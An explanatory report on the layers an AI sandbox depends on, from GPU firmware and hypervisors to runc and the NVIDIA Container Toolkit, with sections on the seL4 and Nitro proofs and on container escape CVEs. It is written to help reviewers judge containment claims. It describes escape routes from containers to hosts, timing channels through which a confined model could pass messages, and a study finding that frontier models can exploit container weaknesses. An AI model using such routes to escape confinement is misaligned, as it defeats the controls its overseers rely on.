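# The unverified layers beneath an AI sandbox, from GPU firmware to hypervisors

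## What an AI sandbox rests on

An AI sandbox is an environment meant to confine an AI system, or the code it runs, to certain files and a fixed share of memory and processor time. It may also block network access entirely. Developers use sandboxes because AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, now read code repositories, call other programs and execute commands with little human supervision. The sandbox is software that runs on an operating system, which depends on firmware, which runs on chips. A flaw in any of these layers can undo the confinement, even if the sandbox itself is carefully written. Very little of the software and hardware beneath the sandbox has been mathematically proven correct.

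Containing a model is a different problem from making sure it has good intentions. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still take a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what it can do, while an attacker who has hijacked a model gains nothing if the surrounding system blocks the resulting action. Rashidi surveyed 39 papers on such systems and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. A reviewer judging a containment claim therefore has no ranking to consult and has to examine the sandbox layer by layer.

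### One request, from the agent to the GPU

Suppose an agent is speeding up a numerical routine and writes a small program to try an idea on a GPU, the kind of chip that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The request to run that program can pass through all of the following layers, though many servers lack some of them.

The agent's code starts as an ordinary process with the rights of one user account. To open a file or reach a device, it must make a system call, a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Some sandboxes put their boundary above the kernel, inside a language runtime such as the Java virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) treats these runtime-based sandboxes as one class, alongside those that share the host's kernel and those that give each workload its own kernel.

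The process usually runs inside a container, an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating-system kernel. A container has no privileged code of its own and relies on the kernel to enforce its boundary. The tool that sets up the container often has administrator rights on the machine while doing so.

If the operator wants a stronger boundary, the container runs inside a virtual machine and shares that machine's kernel instead of the host's. This guest kernel controls everything inside the virtual machine and, if the isolation works, nothing outside it. The hypervisor, which has more privilege than the guest kernel, creates virtual machines and keeps them apart from one another and from the host. It assigns each guest its physical memory and supplies its disks and network cards. The host kernel controls all of the physical machine's memory, processes and devices. On many Linux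 servers, the hypervisor and the host kernel overlap because the hypervisor, KVM, is part of the host kernel. A separate program, such as QEMU or Firecracker, emulates the guest's hardware devices.

The next layer is the GPU driver, the software the computer uses to control the GPU. Part of it runs with kernel privileges, so a memory error there is a memory error in the kernel. The GPU's firmware is below the driver. It runs on small processors inside the card and helps schedule work and manage the card. Outsiders often cannot inspect it, and the operating system cannot easily observe it.

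Server firmware runs before the operating system and starts it, so it can start an altered one. This layer also includes the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators switch on, monitor and reinstall the server remotely. The interconnects carry data within the server (PCI Express), between GPUs (NVLink) and between servers (Ethernet or InfiniBand). Some let one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the second machine's processor.

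Orchestration software, usually Kubernetes, assigns containers to machines across the cluster. Anyone with full control of it can start a highly privileged workload on any of those machines, so in practice controlling it is equivalent to controlling every host kernel in the cluster.

### The trusted computing base

Security engineers call all the components whose failure could break a sandbox's confinement its trusted computing base. "Trusted" means only that the confinement relies on these components, whether or not anyone has checked them.

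The components in the base depend on where the boundary lies. In a container sandbox, the base includes the shared kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in small virtual machines, explains that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. If the operator moves the same code into a virtual machine, the guest kernel is no longer part of the base, because agent code that took over that kernel would still have to get past the hypervisor.

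The host kernel stays in the base either way, but the confined code can reach more or less of it depending on the design. An ordinary Linux process can make hundreds of system calls, many with complicated options, whereas a guest under Firecracker has a few emulated devices to work with. gVisor instead keeps the container but intercepts its system calls with a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program, which measurably slows the confined code.

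The size of the trusted computing base is distinct from its exposure, meaning the part of the base to which confined code can send input of its own choosing. Operators should still patch flaws in unexposed components, but confined code cannot trigger those flaws directly.

### Direct memory access and the IOMMU

GPUs complicate this picture because of how they handle memory. When a program in a virtual machine reads an address, the processor translates that address twice, first with tables that the guest kernel maintains and then with the hypervisor's own tables. The second translation confines the guest because it lets the processor reach only memory that the hypervisor has assigned to that guest, whatever the guest kernel writes in its tables.

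A GPU bypasses those tables. To move large amounts of data quickly, it reads and writes main memory by itself, a technique called direct memory access (DMA). Without a check, software that controls the GPU could direct it to read memory belonging to the host or to another guest. The IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and main memory, provides that check. It translates each device's addresses with a separate set of tables, so the device reaches only the regions the host has opened to it.

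This matters most with passthrough, in which the host gives a guest direct access to a physical device. The test set-up in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) is a careful example. Five of its 33 target virtual machines had GPU passthrough, and each GPU was alone in its IOMMU group, the smallest set of devices that the hardware can isolate from others. The paper still describes passthrough as weakening the isolation boundary.

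The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device may read and write. It doesn't prevent problems inside the device, such as a fault in the GPU's firmware or one program's data remaining in the GPU's own memory when the next program starts. It also depends on tables that the host's software fills in. If an administrator leaves the IOMMU off, or the host gives a device access to too much memory, the workload will probably run as usual and nobody will notice.

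### Three arrangements

Containment claims about AI systems cover very different machines. Three arrangements span most of the range.

In arrangement A, the confined code has direct access to a GPU. An agent needs this access to write and run GPU programs, as in the example above. The access may come through a container that shares the host's driver or through a virtual machine with passthrough.

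In arrangement B, the confined code runs on a virtual machine that has only ordinary processors. The AI model runs on separate GPU machines, and the two sides communicate through a narrow interface, such as one that carries only text in each direction.

In arrangement C, everything runs on physically separate machines with no outside network.

A sandbox with a GPU exposes more layers than one without, because the confined code can allocate memory on the card, load its own instructions there and send it streams of commands. With a container, all of this goes to a driver in the host's kernel, and from there to the firmware. With passthrough, the driver runs in the guest, so the host's copy is no longer exposed, but the guest controls the card more directly and the host depends on the IOMMU and the card's firmware to limit it. If the GPUs are linked to one another, the confined code can reach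 those links too. Convenience can also increase exposure. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a working set-up that uses a virtual machine for full isolation but containers for GPU jobs, because passthrough was too cumbersome.

In B, the confined code can reach the guest kernel, the hypervisor with its few devices, and whatever service answers on the interface. *Tracekit Box* shows how narrow such an interface can be, though it does not involve GPUs. Its host offers the guest only chosen channels. The virtual machine holds placeholders instead of real passwords and keys, and a proxy on the host inserts the real value when a request goes to an approved address.

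B is the safer arrangement even though the model, which may be what people are worried about, sits on the GPU machines. The model is data there. The serving software runs a fixed set of GPU programs over the model's weights, and the model's output changes the numbers those programs process but not the programs themselves. The serving software is still exposed, because it has to process whatever the confined code sends. If the operator widens the interface until the confined code can submit its own GPU programs, B becomes equivalent to A, except that the confined code reaches the GPU over a network.

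C instead limits what code can reach after an escape, which is a crossing from inside a container or virtual machine to the host or to another tenant. It does not shorten the stack, and confined code may or may not have direct GPU access. Escaped code could reach the rest of the isolated cluster but would have no route to the internet. That isolation depends on cables, radios, management networks and the people who carry data in and out, so a reviewer has to check those as well.

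### Reading a CVE entry and its score

Much of the public evidence about these layers is in CVE records. A CVE is the public identifier of a known vulnerability. Authorised organisations assign CVEs under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026. The organisation with the most appropriate remit, often the product's supplier, gets the first chance to assign one. Each record must name a product that is or may be affected, state the type or cause of the flaw if the assigner knows it, describe the flaw in prose and link to a public reference. It should also list fixed versions, although a flaw can receive a CVE before a fix exists.

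These rules make a count of CVEs a poor measure of quality. Assigners should not give identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a laboratory's in-house scheduler can have serious flaws and no CVEs. Products that share the same faulty code share one identifier. Physical attacks generally do not qualify unless the product claims to protect against them or has a feature that does, which matters for anyone relying on locked rooms in arrangement C. A long list of entries may also mean that many people have looked for flaws.

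Most entries come with a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security response teams, owns the scoring system. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or above count as critical. Each score has a vector string, a line of abbreviations that records how the analyst arrived at it. The string is more useful than the score for questions of containment.

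The attack vector metric records whether an attacker can strike over a network or must already be on the machine. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) scores remote flaws higher because more people could exploit them. That reasoning does not apply to a sandbox, because confined code is already running on the machine, usually with a user account. A flaw marked "local, low privileges" may therefore require only the access that the code already has.

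The impact fields in CVSS version 4.0 separate harm to the vulnerable system from harm to "subsequent" systems beyond it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker in a virtual machine read or delete the host's files, which harms both. Version 3.1, which is still common, marks such a flaw with S:C, for "scope changed".

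A CVSS base score does not describe a particular deployment. It is usually the only score shown, and it assumes a reasonable worst case and a system in the vulnerable configuration. Adjustments for local defences belong to a separate group of environmental metrics, which only the operator can fill in. Analysts must score a flaw in a shared library separately for each product that includes it, and if a product never calls the faulty function, FIRST puts the severity for that product at 0. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk" and explains that NVD analysts give a flaw published without any details a 10.0, so missing information can inflate a score to the maximum.

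It also matters who produced a severity score, because for many flaws the only score is now the supplier's. Submissions of CVEs rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since April 2026 NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs the database, no longer adds details to every entry. It also no longer routinely scores flaws that the assigner has already scored. Kovacs (2026) reports in *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot* that a new directive, BOD 26-04, tells US federal agencies to rank flaws by real-world risk rather than by severity alone.

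CVE-2025-23266 is a vulnerability in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 9.0. According to the accompanying vector string, an attacker needs a low-privileged account (PR:L) and a position on an adjacent network or in a similarly limited domain (AV:A). The attack is not complex (AC:L) and requires no action from anyone else (UI:N). The damage extends beyond the vulnerable component (S:C), and the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high. NVIDIA assigned the identifier, and a month after publication the National Vulnerability Database still listed the entry as awaiting analysis.

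Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* rates the same flaw Important rather than Critical, mainly because of what an attacker needs beforehand. It lists the company's RHEL AI product as unaffected because of the toolkit versions and settings that product uses. A reviewer can't tell from either rating whether a given sandbox is vulnerable. In arrangement A with containers, the reviewer has to check the host's toolkit version and settings. In arrangement B, the machine that runs the confined code has no GPU and doesn't need the toolkit.

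### Five grades of assurance

CVE entries record where a layer has failed, but they don't give a positive reason to rely on it. To find one, a reviewer asks whether each layer is proved, audited, attested, tested or simply trusted.

A layer is proved if someone has formally verified it, meaning they have completed a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code meets a written specification under stated assumptions. The usual example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel.

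A layer is audited if independent people have examined its design or code against stated requirements and reported the result. Some Linux distributions have earned ratings as high as EAL4+ under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The highest level is EAL7. Each certificate covers a particular version in a particular configuration.

Attestation is signed evidence from hardware about which software and firmware a machine has loaded. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, for instance, works with a security chip that stores measurements of a server's software as it starts, and confidential computing extends the idea to protected workloads. Attestation identifies the code but does not show whether it has flaws, since a flawed firmware image produces equally valid evidence. It is most valuable when combined with an audit, because an audit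 of one version is of little use to an operator who cannot tell whether the server is running that version.

A layer is tested if people or automated tools have attacked or exercised it and the results were recorded. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, according to Rashidi, contestants earned $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws. They demonstrated flaws in all three coding agents on offer (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor). Tests like these are good at showing that flaws exist. If no one breaks a product, that shows only that those contestants failed to break it in those few days, so the reviewer needs to know how hard they tried.

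The operator trusts everything else only because the supplier shipped it and the machine will not run without it. This includes a GPU's closed firmware when the operator has neither its source code nor an independent report on it. Attestation can confirm that the card is running the supplier's official image, which rules out tampering but not the supplier's own mistakes.

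## Reading what a kernel or hypervisor proof covers

Proof is the strongest of these grades, but every proof covers particular code in a particular configuration. Suppliers who call a product "verified" don't always make clear which code and configuration they mean, so the reviewer's job is to find out what the proof covers and what it leaves out. Two systems are worth studying closely. seL4 is a kernel whose developers have published their proofs and a list of what those proofs assume. The Nitro Isolation Engine is a small part of the hypervisor that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs on some of its cloud servers.

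### From specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel. It handles memory protection, scheduling and messages between programs, and leaves most other work, including device drivers, to ordinary programs outside it. Programs hold capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each grant a right to one object, such as permission to write to a region of memory. On some processors seL4 can also act as a hypervisor.

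The central proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what its specification allows, a property logicians call refinement. The specification describes mathematically what each system call may do, and the C code implements this with pointers and packed bits. The developers defined a relation that matches states of the C program to states of the specification, then proved that every kernel operation preserves the match. If the two start in matching states, they still match after any number of calls.

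The seL4 project calls this result functional correctness, and completed the first version of the proof in 2009. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as buffer overflows and null-pointer dereferences, because the specification does not allow them. The specification may allow other behavior that an operator did not expect, which is one reason the developers still test verified code.

A processor runs the compiler's output rather than the C code, and compilers have bugs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, reports on its page *The seL4 verification project* that it has also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code on 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (Heiser, 2021) reported that RISC-V was the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof. On other processors, the operator has to trust the compiler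 as well.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel can be functionally correct and still fail to isolate programs, because the specification it implements might let one program read another's memory. The developers therefore proved further theorems about the specification and showed that they also hold for the code. Integrity means a program cannot modify data without authorisation. Availability means it cannot interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means it cannot learn information from other programs without explicit authorisation.

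Confidentiality is the hardest to define, because a leak can happen without changing anything that belongs to the victim. The usual definition is noninterference. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with an example of two machines, each with a public register and a private one. Their public registers match, so an observer who sees only those can't tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 only for some values of the private register. If the public registers now differ, the observer has learned something about the private values. A system has noninterference if any two states that look the same to the observer before a step also look the same after it.

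Ordinary refinement does not necessarily preserve a specification's confidentiality in the code. If the specification leaves a choice open, code that bases that choice on a secret still refines the specification but leaks the secret. A reviewer of a confidentiality proof about a specification should check that the proof extends to the implementation, as seL4's does.

The security theorems also have conditions that the operator must meet. Integrity between two components requires that neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality holds only between domains, which are groups of programs that the scheduler runs in fixed time slots. Until June 2026, developers had to compile a single, permanent schedule into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the seL4 proofs, then added and verified an interface that lets a running system switch between several fixed schedules, for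 example to use longer slots while virtual machines start. Some configurations also have a verified program that sets up access rights at boot from a written description. Without it, a set-up mistake can leave two programs sharing memory even if the kernel works correctly.

### What would follow if an assumption failed

seL4's own list of assumptions, *What the Proofs Assume*, is more useful to a reviewer than the theorems because it shows where a fault could still occur.

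On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly handle kernel entry and exit and direct hardware access. The developers have reviewed these lines by hand, but the proof assumes they are correct. If they were wrong, the kernel might return to one program with another program's values still in the processor's registers, leaking data even if the C code were correct.

The proof begins once the kernel is in memory and in a consistent initial state, so it doesn't cover about 1,200 lines of boot code. A mistake in that code could, for instance, give a program the right to write to memory that the kernel uses. The kernel would still follow the specification at every later step, but from an initial state that the theorem doesn't cover.

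The kernel must also manage caches and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), the processor's store of recent address translations. When the kernel takes a page of memory away from a program, it must clear the old translation, and the proof assumes that the code for this works. If that code failed, the program could keep using the page after the kernel's tables no longer allowed it, perhaps even after another program had received the page. Trustworthy Systems is investigating how to include the TLB in the proofs and describes the problem as unsolved.

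The developers fully verified how the kernel uses virtual memory to protect itself and to separate programs. But address translation also affects the kernel's own reads and writes. The developers wrote out by hand the conditions under which those behave normally, then proved that the kernel meets them. The proof software cannot check whether the list of conditions is complete. If one were missing, the kernel might read or write a different memory location from the one in the C model, and functional correctness would be in doubt.

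The proof applies to a running system only if the hardware matches the formal model, runs within its operating limits and is free of tampering. If a fault flips a bit in a translation table, a program may gain access to memory that the kernel never assigned to it, even if the C code is proved correct.

For AI hardware, the proof's most important assumption is that only the processor and its memory-management unit access memory directly, or that any other device with direct memory access (DMA) works correctly. A misdirected device could overwrite the kernel, and then none of the theorems would hold. The project says developers must verify the driver of every device that uses DMA. For a GPU, they would have to verify a very large driver and still assume that the firmware inside the card works correctly.

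The last assumption, which applies only to confidentiality, is that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers know this is false. Their proof covers storage inside the kernel but not timing, so a program that times its own memory accesses may be able to infer what another program did with a shared cache. Such a leak might let a confined program learn a key or pass a message to a cooperating program it has no permitted way to contact, but it would not let the program alter anything it has no right to alter.

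seL4's defect record supports this distinction between what the proof covers and what it doesn't. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009. In the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code in its verified configurations, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

### The proofs by processor and configuration

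A proof of seL4 can cover only specific configurations, because the kernel's source code compiles into different programs for different processors and build options. The table combines the seL4 project's list, *Verified Configurations*, with the binary proof on RISC-V and Proofcraft's results from summer 2026.

| Configuration | Example hardware | Hypervisor mode | Completed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
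| ARMv7 | Sabre Lite board | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code, system initialisation |
| ARMv7 with virtualisation | Tegra TK1, Odroid XU4 | Yes | Functional correctness |
| AArch64 (64-bit Arm) | Jetson TX2 | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | HiFive board | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, machine code |
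| RISC-V with MCS | HiFive board | No | Functional correctness |
| x86, 64-bit | Generic PC | No | Functional correctness |

Small configuration differences can change what a proof covers. The Sabre Lite configuration has the full set of proofs but doesn't support floating-point arithmetic. The configuration for the IMX8MM-EVK, another ARMv7 board, supports it but has only a proof of functional correctness. On x86, the proof doesn't cover the fast path, a shortcut through the kernel for common operations.

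Proofcraft announced the confidentiality proof for AArch64, funded by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, on 21 August 2026. This proof is the most relevant of these results to servers, because modern Arm server chips use AArch64 and the proof includes hypervisor mode. Proofs of system initialisation on AArch64 have only begun.

In mixed-criticality systems (MCS), urgent and less important tasks share a processor. Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof for the MCS version on RISC-V on 29 June 2026, and is now moving it to 64-bit Arm under a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Cars and other real-time machines need MCS more than data centres do.

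### Whether the proof applies to a machine-learning server

A typical machine-learning server has many processor cores, runs virtual machines and gives GPUs direct access to memory. The seL4 proofs do not fully cover any of these three features.

The seL4 developers support multicore operation, including with virtualisation, and consider it generally stable, but no completed proof covers it. The existing proofs assume the kernel does one thing at a time. With two cores, one can change a table while the other is reading it, and the number of orderings to consider grows very quickly. One way to avoid this is to run a separate copy of the kernel on each core. At a German research summit in April 2026, Proofcraft's chief scientist reported on work to extend the proofs to this arrangement, which the company calls a static multikernel.

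On Intel-style processors, hypervisors rely on an extension called VT-x, and the IOMMU is called VT-d. seL4's *Supported platforms* lists both as features the kernel can use on an ordinary PC. But according to the project's notes on seL4, the x86 proof covers the kernel without either feature and includes no security theorems. An x86 hypervisor built on seL4 is therefore an unverified configuration, and the project has found defects in the kernel's multicore and VT-x code.

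The proofs also omit IOMMU support on Arm, where the unit is called an SMMU. The seL4 project states that none of the kernel's verified configurations covers address translation for devices. The kernel can program an IOMMU on some hardware, which is far better than leaving the unit off, but the operator then relies on testing for that part.

No current seL4 proof therefore covers arrangement A, with its direct GPU access. Arrangement B removes the GPU from the machine that runs the confined code, but that machine probably still has a network card and a disk controller that use DMA, and it would have to run on a single core to stay within the proof. The verified configurations would better suit a small gateway between the two sides of arrangement B. The gateway only has to pass text, so it could run on one core with very few devices, though its network driver would still need verification.

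### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS split its existing commercial hypervisor in two. Since 2017, the Nitro Hypervisor had kept customers' virtual machines apart while also handling device drivers and business logic, which made it too complicated to verify. AWS moved the isolation work into a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed privileges from everything else.

The old hypervisor still controls when a virtual machine is created, how much memory it gets and when it runs, but it can no longer access a guest's memory or registers by itself. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes an engine beneath the hypervisor that controls the stage-two translation tables, which confine each guest to its assigned memory. The hypervisor must send the engine a request for any operation that affects a guest, and the engine checks each request before acting. If the design works,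 a bug in the scheduling code can stop a guest from running but cannot expose the guest's data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, divided KVM into a small core and a set of untrusted services so that they could prove security properties of the whole by verifying the core. *Formalization of security*, a 2026 survey, describes the confidentiality and integrity results for KVM as proofs about a model of the hypervisor. These results do not apply to KVM in an ordinary Linux kernel, where it is not divided this way.

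AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a form of Rust that leaves out features that are difficult to reason about. For each operation, the engineers wrote a contract that lists what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. They then used Isabelle/HOL, the same proof software that seL4's developers use, to prove that the operation always finishes and leaves the system in the state the contract specifies. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that sends a request to switch itself on. It must already be on to send the request, so the engine returns an error code, and the contract requires that nothing else in the system changes. This requirement makes the contract stronger than a test, which would normally check the error code and little more.

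These contracts establish functional correctness, memory safety and the absence of runtime errors. A separate proof covers confidentiality and integrity. It models each operation as a single step and uses noninterference to show that a guest's private state stays hidden from an observer, except for information the rules allow to be released. Integrity here means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

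The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by 2026. Amazon Science calls this comparable in scale to seL4, whose proofs run to nearly a million lines according to Trustworthy Systems. These line counts are not a good guide to coverage, because proof length also depends on the proof style and the amount of automation.

### Where the Nitro proof stops

The proofs for AWS Nitro cover only part of its Isolation Engine, although AWS describes Nitro as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that they currently cover only the hypercalls, or requests to the hypervisor, that start, run and tear down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented the work at the ITP 2026 conference on theorem proving, give a more detailed list that also includes guest power management, various utility calls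 and some of the code that handles aborts, which are events such as a guest trying to access memory it does not have. The proofs do not yet cover the management of PCI devices or the virtual interrupt controller.

The gap around PCI devices matters most here because a GPU is normally a PCI device. Passthrough requires the hypervisor to map the card's registers into the guest and limit the card's DMA. Until the proofs extend to PCI device management, they don't show that the engine does this correctly.

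Saidi names the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions and refers readers to a white paper for the rest. Because it assumes the compiler is correct, this proof gives a weaker guarantee about the machine code than seL4's does on ARMv7 or RISC-V, where the developers checked the machine code. A compiler bug could, for example, drop a check that is in the source code. The proof also depends on the team's mathematical definition of μRust matching what the real compiler does.

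Concurrency also needs close review, because the engine runs only on Graviton5 processors, which have 192 cores each. The confidentiality proof treats each operation as indivisible, which is reasonable only if locks prevent operations from interfering with each other. AWS proved the locks and similar building blocks correct with two other tools, Iris and Verus. Parno (2026) confirms in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Verus covers key components of the engine. Amazon Science has promised a later account of how the team reasons about concurrent code. A reviewer should find out how the results from the different tools fit together, since a mismatch could leave a gap that no single tool would detect.

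To limit some timing channels, AWS assigns whole processor cores to each instance, its term for a rented virtual machine, so that customers do not share a core or its level 1 and level 2 caches. This design removes some of the best-known leaks between neighbouring virtual machines, but it is not a formal proof, and it covers only resources that belong to a core.

The theorems protect each virtual machine's private state from other virtual machines and from the demoted hypervisor. If an AI system runs in one virtual machine, this is good evidence that it cannot read or alter another virtual machine's memory through the operations that the proofs cover. The theorems do not limit which websites the AI system's virtual machine can contact or which passwords the operator has left inside it. They also do not isolate two agents from each other if both run in containers on the same virtual machine.

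### Which instances carry it, and whether any has a GPU

Saidi says the engine is available on all instances based on Graviton5, AWS's own general-purpose processor. The first such instances were M9g and M9gd. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that AWS announced more Graviton5 instances on 1 December 2026, with faster networking, up to 120 terabytes of local storage or up to 3 terabytes of memory. In the announcement, AWS says they are for work such as databases and chip design, and does not mention GPUs.

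AWS launched its newest GPU instances, the P7 series, separately on the same day. They run on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*), and there is no public evidence that they carry the Isolation Engine. This is easy to miss because AWS uses the name Nitro for its network cards, its security chip and its hypervisor, and every EC2 instance uses some of them. AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, offered "enhanced security through Nitro" in a keynote as a reason to rent NVIDIA GPUs from the company (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). The cards and the hypervisor may well enhance security, but that is not evidence that the formal proof covers a GPU instance.

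The engine could therefore plausibly be used in arrangement B, on the machine that runs the confined code, where it would protect the server's other tenants from that code. The GPU machines would need a separate justification.

### Questions to ask about a "verified" system

A supplier with a real proof should be able to answer most of these questions from existing documents.

1. Which component does the theorem concern? A related product may share only the engineering culture. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists Firecracker under the heading "Same Rigor, Broader Impact", but the slide describes a "security-first approach" and gives no theorem for it.

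2. Which property did the developers prove? Memory safety rules out a large class of bugs, but a memory-safe hypervisor can still give a guest the wrong page.

3. Is the proof about a model, the source code or the machine code? For a model, ask what connects it to the program that runs. For source code, ask which compiler the operator has to trust.

4. Which version, processor and build options does it cover? The operator should be able to name the exact configuration on the server and show that it matches. Debugging and profiling features need particular attention, because no verified seL4 configuration takes them into account.

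5. Does it include multiple cores, virtualisation and the IOMMU? If the server uses a feature that the proof leaves out, the claim has to rest on testing or audit for that feature.

6. Which operations can confined code call that have no proof yet? Ask for a list, since a percentage can hide the one call that matters.

7. What are the assumptions, and who has checked each of them? An assumption about firmware might have an audit behind it, or nothing at all.

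8. What must the operator set up correctly for the theorem to apply? Ask to see the actual access rights and device assignments, and how the operator would notice if someone changed them.

9. Which leaks does the confidentiality theorem exclude or permit? If the concern is a model that passes messages to another program, timing channels matter as much as stored data.

10. Can outsiders rerun the proof? seL4's proofs are on GitHub. AWS has said that it plans to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the Nitro System in 2023, before AWS introduced the engine, so that review is no substitute for an independent check of the proof.

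11. Is the proved boundary the one that the sandbox relies on? A proof that separates virtual machines does not help if the agent and the files it must not read are in the same virtual machine.

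## Checking containers and cluster orchestration

Many AI agents run in ordinary containers, which rely on the Linux kernel for isolation. Nobody has formally verified the kernel, so a reviewer has to judge a container by its design, its settings and its record of flaws. That record is now long enough to show where containers tend to fail.

### How a container starts

The kernel uses namespaces to give a container's processes their own view of files, network connections and other processes, and control groups to limit their memory and processor time. A system-call filter can also block some of their requests to the kernel. The remaining requests still go straight to the shared kernel, where a serious memory error in one permitted system call can undo all of these restrictions.

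Another program has to set up the restrictions, and on Linux this is usually runc. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use runc by default, as CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) explains. Runc normally starts with administrator rights. It creates the namespaces, mounts the files from the container's image (the package of files and settings that the container starts from) and hides sensitive kernel files. It then gives up its privileges and starts the confined program. For a short time, runc therefore has administrator rights while handling files that someone else may have written.

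In November 2025, runc's maintainers fixed three flaws in this set-up work, each of which allowed a full escape from the container to the host. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that an attacker would need to start a container with custom mount settings, which can come from an untrusted image or a Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image). The fixes are in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. Sarai calls the mistakes "very easy-to-make logic flaws", and two other runtimes, youki and crun, had similar ones.

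One of the three, CVE-2025-52881, goes back to 2019. According to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025), it exists because the fix for an earlier flaw was incomplete. The maintainers knew that fix was limited and were working on a more thorough one when outsiders reported the problem. They have since checked every write operation in runc and found no other dangerous ones. That is useful evidence, but it falls short of an independent audit because the maintainers were checking their own code.

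Who was at risk depended heavily on settings. A user namespace can map the container's root account to an unprivileged account on the host, and Sarai lists this as a mitigation for two of the flaws. For CVE-2025-52881, the suggested mitigation is a rootless container, in which runc itself runs with reduced privileges. AppArmor and SELinux, two kernel modules that restrict what programs may do, cannot stop the full version of that flaw. The developers of LXC, another container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure. A reviewer should find out whether the confined code runs as root and, if so, which host account that root account maps to.

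*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called SandboxEscapeBench and found that frontier models can exploit known container weaknesses.

### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

Giving a container a GPU adds another privileged program to the set-up. An ordinary container can't access the host's GPU and lacks the driver libraries, which must match the host's driver. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit provides both the access and the libraries. It relies on hooks, small programs that the container runtime calls at fixed points while a container starts, and some of these run with full privileges on the host.

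The toolkit's first recorded serious escape vulnerability was CVE-2024-0132, which NVIDIA fixed in September 2024. It was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which the software checked something and acted on it later, after it could have changed. An attacker who supplied a crafted image could cross from the container to the host. The Hacker News (2025) gives its CVSS score as 9.0.

The fix was incomplete. The security company Trend Micro found in October 2024 that a crafted container could still reach the host's file system on patched systems. NVIDIA published the remaining problem as CVE-2025-23359 in February 2025, with a score of 8.3. For about five months, operators who had promptly installed the first fix could have believed they were safe while the default configuration was still vulnerable.

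The second fix can be turned off. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) lists all versions up to 1.17.3 as affected and explains that the fix changes the toolkit's default behaviour. The toolkit no longer places certain compatibility libraries from the image where programs in the container will automatically find them. Because some applications need the old behaviour, NVIDIA added a setting that restores it, with a warning that doing so removes the protection. An operator can therefore run a fixed version and still have the flaw, so the reviewer needs to see the configuration file as well as the version number.

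CVE-2025-23266 followed in July 2025. Wiz, a cloud security company, had reported it to NVIDIA two months earlier at Pwn2Own Berlin. NVIDIA's CVE record classifies it as an untrusted search path, which means a program looks for files it needs in a place an attacker can influence. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to a hook that ran with privileges on the host but took some of its settings from the container image. Wiz demonstrated full control of the host, which on a shared GPU server would have exposed other customers' data and models.

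NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters. Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments, according to The Hacker News. The same toolkit release fixed CVE-2025-23267, a less severe flaw in a different hook. Tenable's *NVIDIA Container Toolkit < 1.17.8 Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* lists data tampering and denial of service as its possible effects.

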